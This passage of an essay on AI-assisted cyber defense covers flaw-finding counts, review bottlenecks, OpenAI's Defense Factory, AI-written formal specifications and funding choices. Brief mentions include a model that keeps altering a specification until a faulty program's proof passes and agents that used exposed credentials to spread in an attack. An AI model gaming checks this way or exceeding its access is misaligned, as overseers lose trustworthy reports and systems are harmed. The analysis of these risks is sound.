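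That release, Firefox 150, contained more than ten times as many such fixes as Mozilla had made in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports its findings to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, shown below as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
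| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Maintainers then have to check these reports themselves, and they may have even less time for it than the firms do.

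As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent, that it misses some patches because maintainers don't announce them, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that used an Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. It does not say how severe the companies' flaws were, so they may also have been easier to fix.

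Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard counted 421 patches, while the ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. At least 18 flaws had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. Some of the November totals are lower than October's because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

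In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings and asks people to trust it. Publishing the details before the flaws are fixed would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprints guard against later changes to the findings but do not prove that the unpublished findings are real or serious.

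Even accurate counts would measure defense incompletely. A patch protects users only after they install it, and the dashboard does not track installation. The counts also do not show how many of the 629 repaired flaws attackers would have used. The record is good evidence that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step for many open-source projects, but it is weaker evidence of how much safer anyone has become.

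### One company's order to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers normally review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

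The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this more cautious estimate, AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted AI, and the rest came as they used it more. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that ability builds with experience, but it may also be that more productive developers used AI more.

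The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

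The limit of 40 fixes in the invented queue is therefore partly a choice, because an organization can let some changes through without human review. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. But reversals are a poor measure of security, since a new flaw can go unnoticed for years. The study did not measure security incidents, and most of the added work was on features and ordinary bugs.

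Its result for older code is more discouraging for defenders, because hospitals and utilities often rely on old software. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The company had unlimited AI budgets and unusually enthusiastic managers, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an average.

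A similar but less clear pattern appears in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active developers may account for it.

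### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not.

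Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without more human work, as in the queue. A simplified version of their model with one stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let *X* be AI output and *H* human effort, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Finished output is then

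(½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

Doubling *X* raises finished output by 21%. Raising *X* tenfold raises it by 26%, and even unlimited AI output would add hardly any more. But if people double their effort once *X* has reached 10, finished output almost doubles from there. Extra review capacity is a good example of a complement because it is worth much more once AI is strong.

Release counts are an imperfect measure of defense. Firefox 150 would count as one release despite its 271 repairs, so security could improve a lot without more releases. Demirer and colleagues also left out software that companies use only internally, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

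### What a prepared workflow contains

Suppose an AI reports that the program a water company uses to control its pumps accepts some commands without a password. An unprepared company may spend days finding out who maintains the program and whether anyone has a copy to test. If that preparation is already done, the company can give the AI a self-contained task, with the report, the code and a clear definition of success. The AI has to show the flaw in a test copy, write a patch that blocks those commands, and list every pump station that runs the program.

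The company needs a written procedure that specifies which flaws are urgent and when the AI must stop and ask. It should include what experienced staff know but have never written down, such as the rule against restarting the northern pumps during the morning peak. The company also needs to prepare the data the AI will use, including the program's settings and an up-to-date list of the machines that run it. The test copy can use simulated pumps, so a bad patch won't cut off anyone's water.

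Restricting the AI's permissions limits the damage if it makes a mistake or misbehaves. An organization might let it change the test copy but give it no connection to the real pumps, and issue it passwords that expire after each task. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for security teams, reports that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face used exposed credentials to spread through connected systems.

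Once the patch passes the automatic tests, a named engineer decides whether to install it. A deputy covers nights and holidays, and both know how soon they must answer an urgent request. The company can also decide in advance that some low-risk changes need no human approval. It installs each patch at one station first, watches it for a few hours and then continues with the rest. The old version stays ready, and any operator on duty may restore it. These precautions help limit the damage from a faulty update, such as the one from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

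The company can test all this on ten flaws it has already repaired, recording how long each step takes. If a patch takes twenty minutes to write and nine days to approve, an AI that writes patches faster will not help much.

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI describes a larger version of such a workflow, which it calls the Defense Factory. This is OpenAI's own account, and it sells the AI tools it recommends. The work began as an emergency effort by more than 250 people to find flaws in over 100 service areas. Agents now list the company's systems, search them for flaws, try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy, find the team responsible, and prepare a patch. People review important changes before deployment.

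OpenAI started fixing issues before it had finished preparing, and teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day while others were still listing the systems. At first, people had to look up which team owned each piece of software. OpenAI then put its ownership records into a form that agents could use, and teams eventually accepted 90.6% of the assignments.

Duplicate reports caused so much trouble that OpenAI stopped sending out findings until its agents got better at recognizing duplicates. The agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software, and only 0.81% of findings turned out to be false after this step. If these percentages describe the same set, 1,000 findings would leave about 195 that engineers could trust. Some of the other 805 might still be real, because a flaw may not appear when the test copy lacks a service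 or has the wrong settings. Building working test copies was one of the main constraints.

OpenAI also found that some patches approved by engineers had not reached all of its machines. Its agents now check deployed fixes, but OpenAI does not let them reopen a case automatically, because a fix may only be delayed. OpenAI reversed 0.53% of fixes, which suggests that few caused obvious problems.

OpenAI does not publish the total number of findings or fixes, the hours people spent, or how long repairs took before and after the Defense Factory, so outsiders cannot tell how much it increased the company's capacity. The account is more useful as a list of obstacles that even a rich AI company met, several of which it could have removed earlier. For example, an organization can find out who owns each of its systems without strong AI.

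The playbook proposes a six-week start, with one executive to clear obstacles and another person to run the work. It recommends pausing less important projects to free up staff. A company that can spare 250 people can do this much more easily than a town's water department could.

### Hospitals, utilities and governments

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that access to a strong model is not enough for hospitals, ports and utilities, which also need money, skilled staff and a "trust layer", the experience and tools to supervise AI without disrupting operations. The paper proposes that governments pay for engineers to work inside these organizations, and that national laboratories build simulations of industrial equipment for testing. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

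Governments have similar difficulties. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Vaintrob argued that the US government was falling behind private companies because of slow purchasing, old computer systems, scattered data, a shortage of technical staff and little reward for taking risks. She warned that slow adoption now could lead to reckless adoption later, when a crisis leaves no time for testing. Her suggestions include standard contract terms for AI and letting one agency rely on another's security approval, so that suppliers don't have to repeat the process for each agency.

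Vaintrob also proposes emergency teams of outside experts that the government could bring in during a crisis. But a team that arrives without security clearances, a contract or permission to use an agency's data would face the same delays as everyone else. Agencies would have to arrange these beforehand and practice with the team.

The government has made some progress since then. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year, though clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the increase. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet in use. Gallup finds that federal and state workers have adopted AI quickly but still lag behind leading private industries. Drafting a memo with AI may save an employee time, but it does little for defense if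 the memo waits a month for approval.

Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year in which agencies spend the money. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold by the time that year begins. Even if it doubles only every seven months, it will grow about sixfold. Agencies can't sensibly name the tools they will need so far ahead. They could instead ask for a flexible fund and state the problems it should be used to solve.

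Faster adoption has dangers too. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI systems in use lacked some of the required information about how agencies manage the systems' risks. An organization could save time by removing a duplicate security review with little added risk, but removing its only review would leave it less prepared for AI-enabled attacks.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who want to cut red tape around AI often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, while people who fear catastrophe often expect upheaval within a few years or even weeks. Both could be right about different users. Criminals don't need purchasing approval, so they might adopt a new model within days while a utility waits a year for a contract.

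### Could a funder buy AI labor in a hurry?

Cotra's plan to redirect AI labor toward defense during a short window would require someone to pay for a lot of it at short notice. Ordinary grants are a poor fit because they typically pay a few people's salaries for a year or more, after the funder has spent months assessing the proposal. If a decision takes three months, half of a six-month window is gone before any work starts. An AI project can also spend money very quickly. Sumner's translation of Bun used about $165,000 worth of AI labor in 11 days.

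A funder could have its board approve a spending limit in advance and decide what evidence would be needed to release the money. For example, it might keep ten sample tasks from defensive projects and start buying AI labor once AI completes eight of them to an expert's satisfaction. It could negotiate contracts with several AI companies, since everyone may want computing power at the same time. It could also choose teams that already have suitable tasks and working checks. It could then release the money in steps, paying for $1 million of work and inspecting the results before committing $10 million.

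Some of the money should go to people, because in the hypothetical queue a grant that pays only for more searching produces no additional fixes, however large it is. Anthropic has begun supporting a program that helps open-source maintainers process bug reports. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic plans to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

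### Will these workflows need redoing?

A workflow designed around today's AI may not suit next year's. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped one of its two main AI tools during the study, and three major new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. Brookings warns that a government pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. An organization that spends a year perfecting instructions for one model could lose most of that work.

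Much of a prepared workflow depends little on the model. If a water company changes its AI supplier, it still has the same pumps, the same list of machines and the same engineers who can approve a patch. Suppose the workflow takes 20 weeks to prepare, and five of those go into instructions and connections for a particular tool. Changing tools twice would add at most ten weeks, and less if the new AI can rewrite the old instructions.

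Organizations can keep their AI instructions fairly portable between models by writing them in plain language. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public files on GitHub named AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. A new model can read these files as easily as an older model can, although it may no longer need some of the advice.

An organization will also need to revise its approval rules as AI becomes more reliable. OpenAI began with small batches that people checked, then removed manual steps as the results improved. An organization that records how often its reviewers reject a patch, and why, can use those records to decide when to do the same. If it waits until stronger AI arrives to start, it will have to either review everything slowly or trust a system it has never tested.

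## Which groundwork will stronger AI be able to do for itself?

Stronger AI will probably be able to write most formal specifications, test harnesses and labels itself. People who spend scarce effort now on work that AI will soon do easily may gain very little from it. But AI will not be able to recover observations that nobody recorded, speed up measurements that take a year, or decide for people what they want and whom they trust.

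### The case for leaving the work to AI

Writing specifications by hand is slow. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, spent about 350 person-hours, or nearly six hours per program, writing 60 verified programs in Dafny for problems from a programming contest site. They then gave 11 of the problems to AI models that anyone can download and run. With some help, such as an outline of the program and the verifier's error messages, the best model produced a program that passed verification for 10 of the 11.

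Eleven problems are too few to establish a success rate, but the direction is clear. A specialist who spends six hours on a specification today may save a later AI a few minutes, and could have spent those hours on something AI will be slow at. People working now also have to guess what a later system will need, which its users will know.

Forethought discusses this objection in the appendices to its proposal. Companies may already be doing the most promising work, and they may drop their own plans in response to a funder's project. Suppose a company would have finished a set of security tests in month 18, and a funder pays for similar tests that are ready in month 6. Defenders get the tests a year earlier, but after month 18 they are no better off than if the funder had done nothing. If the company would have finished in month 7, defenders get the tests only one month earlier.

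Automation can make an investment worthless even without a competitor, because a later AI may be able to reproduce a year of expert work for a few dollars. A change of technique can also make the work useless, as happened to Cyc's hand-written rules.

Forethought thinks an investment can still be valuable despite these effects if the speed-up comes at a crucial time, even if everyone else soon catches up. It can also be valuable if the gain lasts because it builds on itself, as it might if the early users of a dataset keep adding to it. To improve the odds, funders can choose work that companies have little reason to pay for, or work that AI will automate slowly because it requires people's input or biological experiments. They can also plan over short periods, in which techniques are less likely to change, or show that a neglected tool is valuable so that companies start to invest in it.

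Forethought also points out that the market might need a year or two to catch up. Writing a specification in 2027 that AI could write in 2028 is still valuable if programmers use it in 2027 to verify software that people depend on. If nobody uses it until 2028, writing it early saves only the cost of having AI write it.

### How well AI wrote specifications in 2026

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six large language models (LLMs) to write specifications in the proof language Rocq for 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the models received a description and a correct program.

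Yang and colleagues scored each specification by testing it on examples. For a sorting problem, a model might be asked to prove that the specification accepts the output 1, 2, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2. Each problem had about 756 correct examples and ten incorrect ones. A specification passed if the model proved that it accepts every correct example and could not prove that it accepts any incorrect one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote all the proofs for the table below because it was the best at writing them.

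| Who wrote the 164 specifications | Proved to accept the first correct example | Passed the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 124 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 2 |

The best AI score was 46 out of 164 (28%), and the human experts scored only 30% after several person-weeks of writing and reviewing. Many more of the experts' specifications were probably right, but Gemini failed to find the proofs. The same is presumably true of many AI-written specifications, so the low scores are only weak evidence that AI misunderstood the problems.

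AI's clearest failures were technical. Thirty-six of Gemini's specifications did not compile, mostly because they confused types of numbers or other data, or did not load a needed library. Yang and colleagues discarded these, but in ordinary use a compiler would report the error and the model could try again. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

### Why a specification can be provable and still wrong

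The programs in that experiment were all correct. People usually verify software because they don't know whether it is correct, and not knowing makes the task harder for AI. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,403 C programs from a programming contest, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Each model read a program and its written requirement, without knowing whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. A verification tool then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

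A specification is faithful if it means the same as the requirement. When the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote clearly faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of their other specifications contained syntax errors, described the wrong behavior, or were too complicated for Wang and colleagues to classify automatically.

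The proof succeeded for 33 of the 903 faulty programs with GPT-5.5 and for 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these specifications were weak, meaning that they allowed wrong answers as well as right ones, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies. More often, the AI had copied the program's mistake into the specification. Suppose a car rental company means to charge for both the first and the last day, but its program leaves out the last. An AI that reads the program may specify the number of days as the last date minus the first. The program then passes verification, and the company keeps undercharging.

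Feedback from the verification tool did not reliably solve this problem. When the models could revise their specifications, the share of faithful ones rose from 25% to 29% overall, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after revising. If a program is faulty, the proof should fail, but a model may keep changing the specification until the proof succeeds.

There are two reasons to expect better results soon. Wang and colleagues tested the models with extended reasoning turned off, and the models seemed to understand the requirements better than their specifications suggest. In a separate test on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 worked through each program in ordinary English and judged whether it met the requirement. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the faulty ones. It apparently struggled mainly with the formal notation, and further training could help with that. But these programs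 averaged only 33 lines, and the requirements in contest problems are clearer than those most companies write.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compared specifications written by three models and two simple rule-based tools for 355 C programs. The verifier could prove the tools' specifications more reliably, and some of the specifications the models wrote were trivially true. But the tools had an easier job, because they covered only basic safety, such as never dividing by zero, while the models could also describe what the program was supposed to do.

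### How researchers measure faithfulness

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, and recommends approximate measures based on examples. A specification is sound on a set of examples if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects.

In one case he describes, automated testing caught a mistake in a specification that expert reviewers had rated as strong. The specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but also accepts [2] and an empty list. If the altered outputs are these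 two and [2, 3, 4], the specification rejects only the last, so its completeness is one third.

Erfan and colleagues used examples in a similar way, running verified programs on test cases that competitive programmers had contributed to a public website, rather than on tests written by the AI.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) has AI do part of the user's checking. One model translates a specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, so it cannot read the intended meaning into the specification. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list. The translation described a list with its last element missing, and the second model detected the difference.

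They tested this tool, also called claimcheck, on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. All 182 flawed Dafny specifications in the set had passed verification. About a third of the pairs contain specifications reworded without changing their meaning, so a model cannot score well just by detecting edits. On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the flawed specifications and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones.

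Suppose a team has 1,000 AI-written specifications, of which 100 are wrong. At these rates, claimcheck would flag about 95 of the wrong ones and 75 of the 900 correct ones. The team would review 170 specifications instead of 1,000, and five or six wrong ones would get through. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the Dafny pairs, which come from short textbook programs with errors that researchers inserted.

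Stronger models may soon make claimcheck unnecessary. Amster and colleagues tried a version of it with four judging models. It raised the weakest model's score by up to 27 points compared with simply asking the model whether the two texts agree, but it did not help the strongest model. The labeled pairs should stay useful for longer, since developers can test any new model on them.

### AI-written harnesses and AI-made labels

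AI can already write useful test harnesses. In November 2024, Google announced that harnesses written or improved by language models had helped it find 26 new flaws in open-source projects. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had probably been there for two decades. AI is well suited to writing harnesses that look for crashes, and to writing tests like Intel's, where an older program supplies the right answers.

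Without such a reference, AI has to work out the expected behavior from a description. Lahiri cites an experiment in which language models wrote checks on what functions should return. The checks caught one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, so newer ones may catch more. METR's disappointing results with AI-designed evaluations suggest that deciding what is worth testing is a separate problem for AI.

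AI can also label data, as SecureBio's models do with suspicious sequences from sewage, but users need to know how often the labels are wrong. Amster and colleagues could measure claimcheck's error rates only because their benchmark already contained the right answers.

Automatic labels that don't come from AI need checking too. Wang and colleagues ran test cases to sort specifications into groups such as faithful, weak and misled, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgments of 150 specifications. People also make mistakes, so several people should check any labels used to judge an AI.

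### What more intelligence cannot replace

Some groundwork depends on records of events that AI cannot repeat. Suppose an electricity company wants AI to notice intruders who tamper with its transformers. During a heat wave in 2028, the AI detects strange readings and must judge whether the heat explains them. If the company has deleted its readings from earlier heat waves, the AI can estimate them from weather records and customers' bills. But the estimates would only show how transformers are expected to behave in the heat, and would miss the odd but harmless behavior that the company needs to know about. AI can help more beforehand, by working out which readings to keep and how to store them cheaply.

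Other measurements take a fixed amount of time. To find out whether a vaccine still protects people a year after the injection, researchers have to wait a year. More volunteers would make the answer more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner. AI might predict the result from volunteers' antibody levels after one month if researchers have already shown that early levels predict later protection in similar vaccines. Researchers can gather that evidence now from vaccines already in use. One slow study could then shorten the testing of many later vaccines, although researchers would still have to confirm each prediction.

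Decisions about what people want are also slow, because people have to make them themselves. Suppose AI can close a city's main water valve when a sensor detects what may be poison. If it closes the valve on a false alarm, 50,000 people lose their water for a day. If it waits for a laboratory to confirm the result, some of them may drink poisoned water. Engineers, health officials and residents have to decide how certain the AI should be before it acts, because the answer depends on how people weigh these two harms. A more intelligent system can estimate the probabilities better, but it has no authority to choose for them.

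AI could help people reach that decision much faster. It could interview the people involved, propose a rule, and show them cases where the rule gives a surprising result. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does this for programmers. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, it is unclear whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. TiCoder looks for inputs that its candidate programs handle differently, suggests an output, and asks the user whether it is right. It then drops the programs that don't fit the answer.

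In a small study, TiCoder helped 15 professional developers correctly judge 84% of AI-written code, up from 40%. The study used benchmark problems, which already have agreed answers. In the water example, residents and engineers might answer the same question differently, and AI could only show them exactly where they disagree. Dodds made a similar point about PDF.

AI may also settle such questions without asking. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarizes a 2025 talk by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who had people and AI agents do the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. In his preliminary results, the agents wrote tidy documents but committed to details too early and lost track of the context. He calls such documents "specifictions". People tended to reformulate the problem several times before writing anything in formal language. An AI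 that prepares a specification for approval should therefore list its assumptions, so that the people approving it can see which choices it made for them.

Consent, legal access and trust depend on other people's agreement. Suppose five hospitals want to let an AI system search their patient records for signs of an outbreak. AI could draft the contract in an afternoon, compare it with privacy law, and answer the lawyers' questions overnight. But if each hospital's board meets every three months and asks for one round of changes, approval may still take six months. A draft that needed no changes would save three months. Where the law also requires patients' consent, some patients may refuse or be impossible to reach.

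People take time to trust an AI system partly because they want to see how it behaves. Doctors who have watched a system give sensible warnings for a year have a reason to act on the next one. Simulated outbreaks could provide some of that experience within weeks. An AI's own argument that it is reliable is a poor substitute, since an unreliable system might argue just as well.

### A test for funders

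Many projects combine work that AI will soon do with work that it can't. For the water valve, agreeing on the rule might take months, while writing it in a formal language might take AI minutes. A funder should therefore put these questions to each part of a proposal separately:

1. If nobody does this now, could AI do it in two years with the material that will exist then, and at what cost?
2. Would a company or government pay for it anyway, and how much later?
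3. Would it still be useful if the next AI systems worked differently?
4. Who will use it, and will it be ready before they need it?

If AI could do the work cheaply in two years, the funder should count only the benefits people will get from it before then.

Suppose twenty small water companies ask a funder for $1 million to record every command and sensor reading from their pumps for three years. Their engineers would also note storms and repairs, and the companies would agree on who may analyze the data. AI could not recreate these records later, and small companies have little reason to pay for years of storage themselves. Any future method could use timestamped readings. The companies could also use the data immediately to find leaks and failing pumps, and after twelve months they would have a full year of ordinary activity for comparison. The project is therefore worth funding, at about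 $17,000 per company per year. The funder should remove any money budgeted for labeling every reading by hand, because AI can do that later.

Suppose a team asks for money to write specifications and proofs in Dafny for 1,000 textbook algorithms. At the pace of Erfan and colleagues, this would take about 5,800 hours, or $580,000 at $100 an hour. The textbooks will still exist in two years, and AI can already do much of this work. Researchers are also using AI to produce verified programs as training data, so similar material will probably appear anyway. The specifications might remain useful if AI techniques change, but the team cannot name anyone who would use them in the meantime, so the project is not worth funding now. It might be if a manufacturer planned to put fifty of these algorithms into hospital equipment next spring, because verifying them would protect patients before AI could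 take over the work.

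## When is a finished defense the better early investment?

If that manufacturer verifies its equipment next spring, patients will be safer from the day hospitals install it. Some people think early money should mostly buy protection like this. They argue that attackers are already using AI, and that a specification or an archive protects nobody until someone turns it into a working defense. They also point out that people gain data and skills by deploying a defense, and that these can help a later AI as much as groundwork prepared for that purpose.

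### The open letter on cyber defense

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They expect attacks that use AI to become far more common and sophisticated within months, and they say defenders have limited time to prepare.

The signatories ask every organization to treat security as an emergency, second only to keeping essential operations running. Organizations should repair their most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the repairs work. If a hospital can't patch a scanner without interrupting care, it should protect it another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet. Most of these measures are finished defenses, though the signatories also want companies to share tested playbooks and information about threats.

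OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that defenders are ahead for now because they can give AI agents direct access to their own code and can use the newest models first. Attackers get similar abilities later from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the defenders' lead shrinks as those models catch up.

Some of the danger is already here. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on American water systems that used a script apparently written by AI. The tools that run pumps and power plants have long had weaknesses, but attackers used to need months of study to exploit them, and AI now saves them much of that work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI and 100 others warn that window to defend against AI attacks* adds that OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in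 the July attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the signatories sell AI, security products, advice or financial services, and many would profit from the surge in spending they call for. The list OpenAI published includes no hospital or water utility, although the letter is largely about protecting them. The signatories' warning is still plausible, because the number of newly reported flaws has more than doubled in a year and an AI-run attack on a real company has already happened. But these facts don't show how much of the damage will come in the next few months and how much later.

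OpenAI's Defense Factory somewhat supports the claim that deploying a defense produces groundwork. As its agents repaired flaws, they recorded what they learned about each system in files for later agents to read. OpenAI also recorded what priority its reviewers would give a finding and why, so it could test the agents' judgment against theirs. A team that had only planned such a workflow would have had no real findings to judge. OpenAI does not report how much time these records save.

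### The Great Refactor

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a much larger finished defense. The project would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code, mainly C and C++, into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. IFP uses the estimate that memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Translating a library into safe Rust can remove nearly all of its memory errors at once, instead of one patch at a time.

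IFP notes that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, so the drop is good evidence for Rust but weaker evidence for translating old code.

IFP wants the work done by a focused research organization, a nonprofit set up for a few years to reach one technical goal. It would employ tens of engineers, researchers and administrators. They would choose libraries that many programs depend on and few people maintain, translate them, check that the new versions behave like the old ones, and help maintainers and Linux distributions switch.

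The budget comes to $1 per line. Sumner's translation of Bun used about 31 cents' worth of AI per line, which would come to about $31 million for the whole project. IFP expects to spend roughly 70% of the budget on expert staff, which would leave about enough to cover that. But Bun had a thorough test suite and its own creator in charge, and many neglected libraries have neither.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million. The average vulnerability then costs $3,000 + 0.005 × $4.8 million = $27,000. Saving $2 billion would mean finding about 74,000 memory errors in the 100 million lines, or one per 1,350 lines.

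The estimated savings depend heavily on the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. They would be about $1 billion at Google's 2026 rate of 1 in 431, and about $5.2 billion at VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%. Both rates describe disclosed flaws, and many of the 74,000 might otherwise stay hidden for years, which would make the true savings smaller. Even so, by IFP's own figures, the project would pay for itself if it achieved only 5% of the expected savings.

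Slow adoption could use up a lot of that margin. Critical infrastructure often runs old software because its operators fear disrupting a stable system, and IFP acknowledges that its project would not solve this. Maintainers who don't know Rust may also refuse the new version. Attackers can also switch to other methods, such as tricking employees. IFP illustrates the neglect of open-source software with Log4j, a library whose 2021 flaw exposed systems around the world. Translating Log4j into Rust would not have fixed that flaw, because the library is written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors.

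The Great Refactor remains a proposal. IFP was still looking for people to build it in June 2026. *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists finding the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

The delay has left users with the old flaws, but it has also made translation easier. According to daily.dev, AI can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with human oversight. In May 2026, Sumner's agents translated a program more than 100 times as long. IFP expected this kind of progress and advised against spending heavily on elaborate software to help 2025 models translate code. The stronger reason to start early is that AI speeds up other work less, such as persuading maintainers to adopt a new version. Much of the Great Refactor's early work would therefore be groundwork, even though its product is a finished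 defense.

### Masks and vaccines

Cotra's rule of doing now what AI will later be worst at also favors some finished defenses, because stockpiles of masks and vaccines take a long time to build. Interviewing Cotra for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin imagined an AI that designs an excellent protective device and tells people to make 10 billion of them, but can't help with the manufacturing. Cotra thinks robots might speed up manufacturing by then, but a government can't count on having enough robots before a pandemic.

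The COVID-19 pandemic showed how long production can take. In March 2020, Robert Kadlec, the US official in charge of health emergencies, told the Senate that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year. The country had about 35 million. The manufacturer 3M had just doubled its worldwide production to nearly 100 million a month. At that rate, making 3.5 billion would have taken it almost three years.

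At about $1 each, the usual price before the shortage, 3.5 billion masks would cost $3.5 billion, plus storage. Manufacturers typically give N95 masks a shelf life of about five years, so a fifth of the stock would need replacing each year, for another $700 million. Hospitals could reduce the waste by using the oldest masks and putting new ones into the stockpile. Reusable rubber respirators may be cheaper over time. Buying 50 million essential workers one each, at $30, would cost $1.5 billion, and a worker could wear the same one for months with occasional new filters.

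Vaccines can take even longer. In November 2001, the US government ordered 155 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine for $428 million, or less than $3 a dose. Regulators licensed it in August 2007, although officials could have used doses sooner in an emergency. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorize it until December. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, unless it also shortened testing or production.

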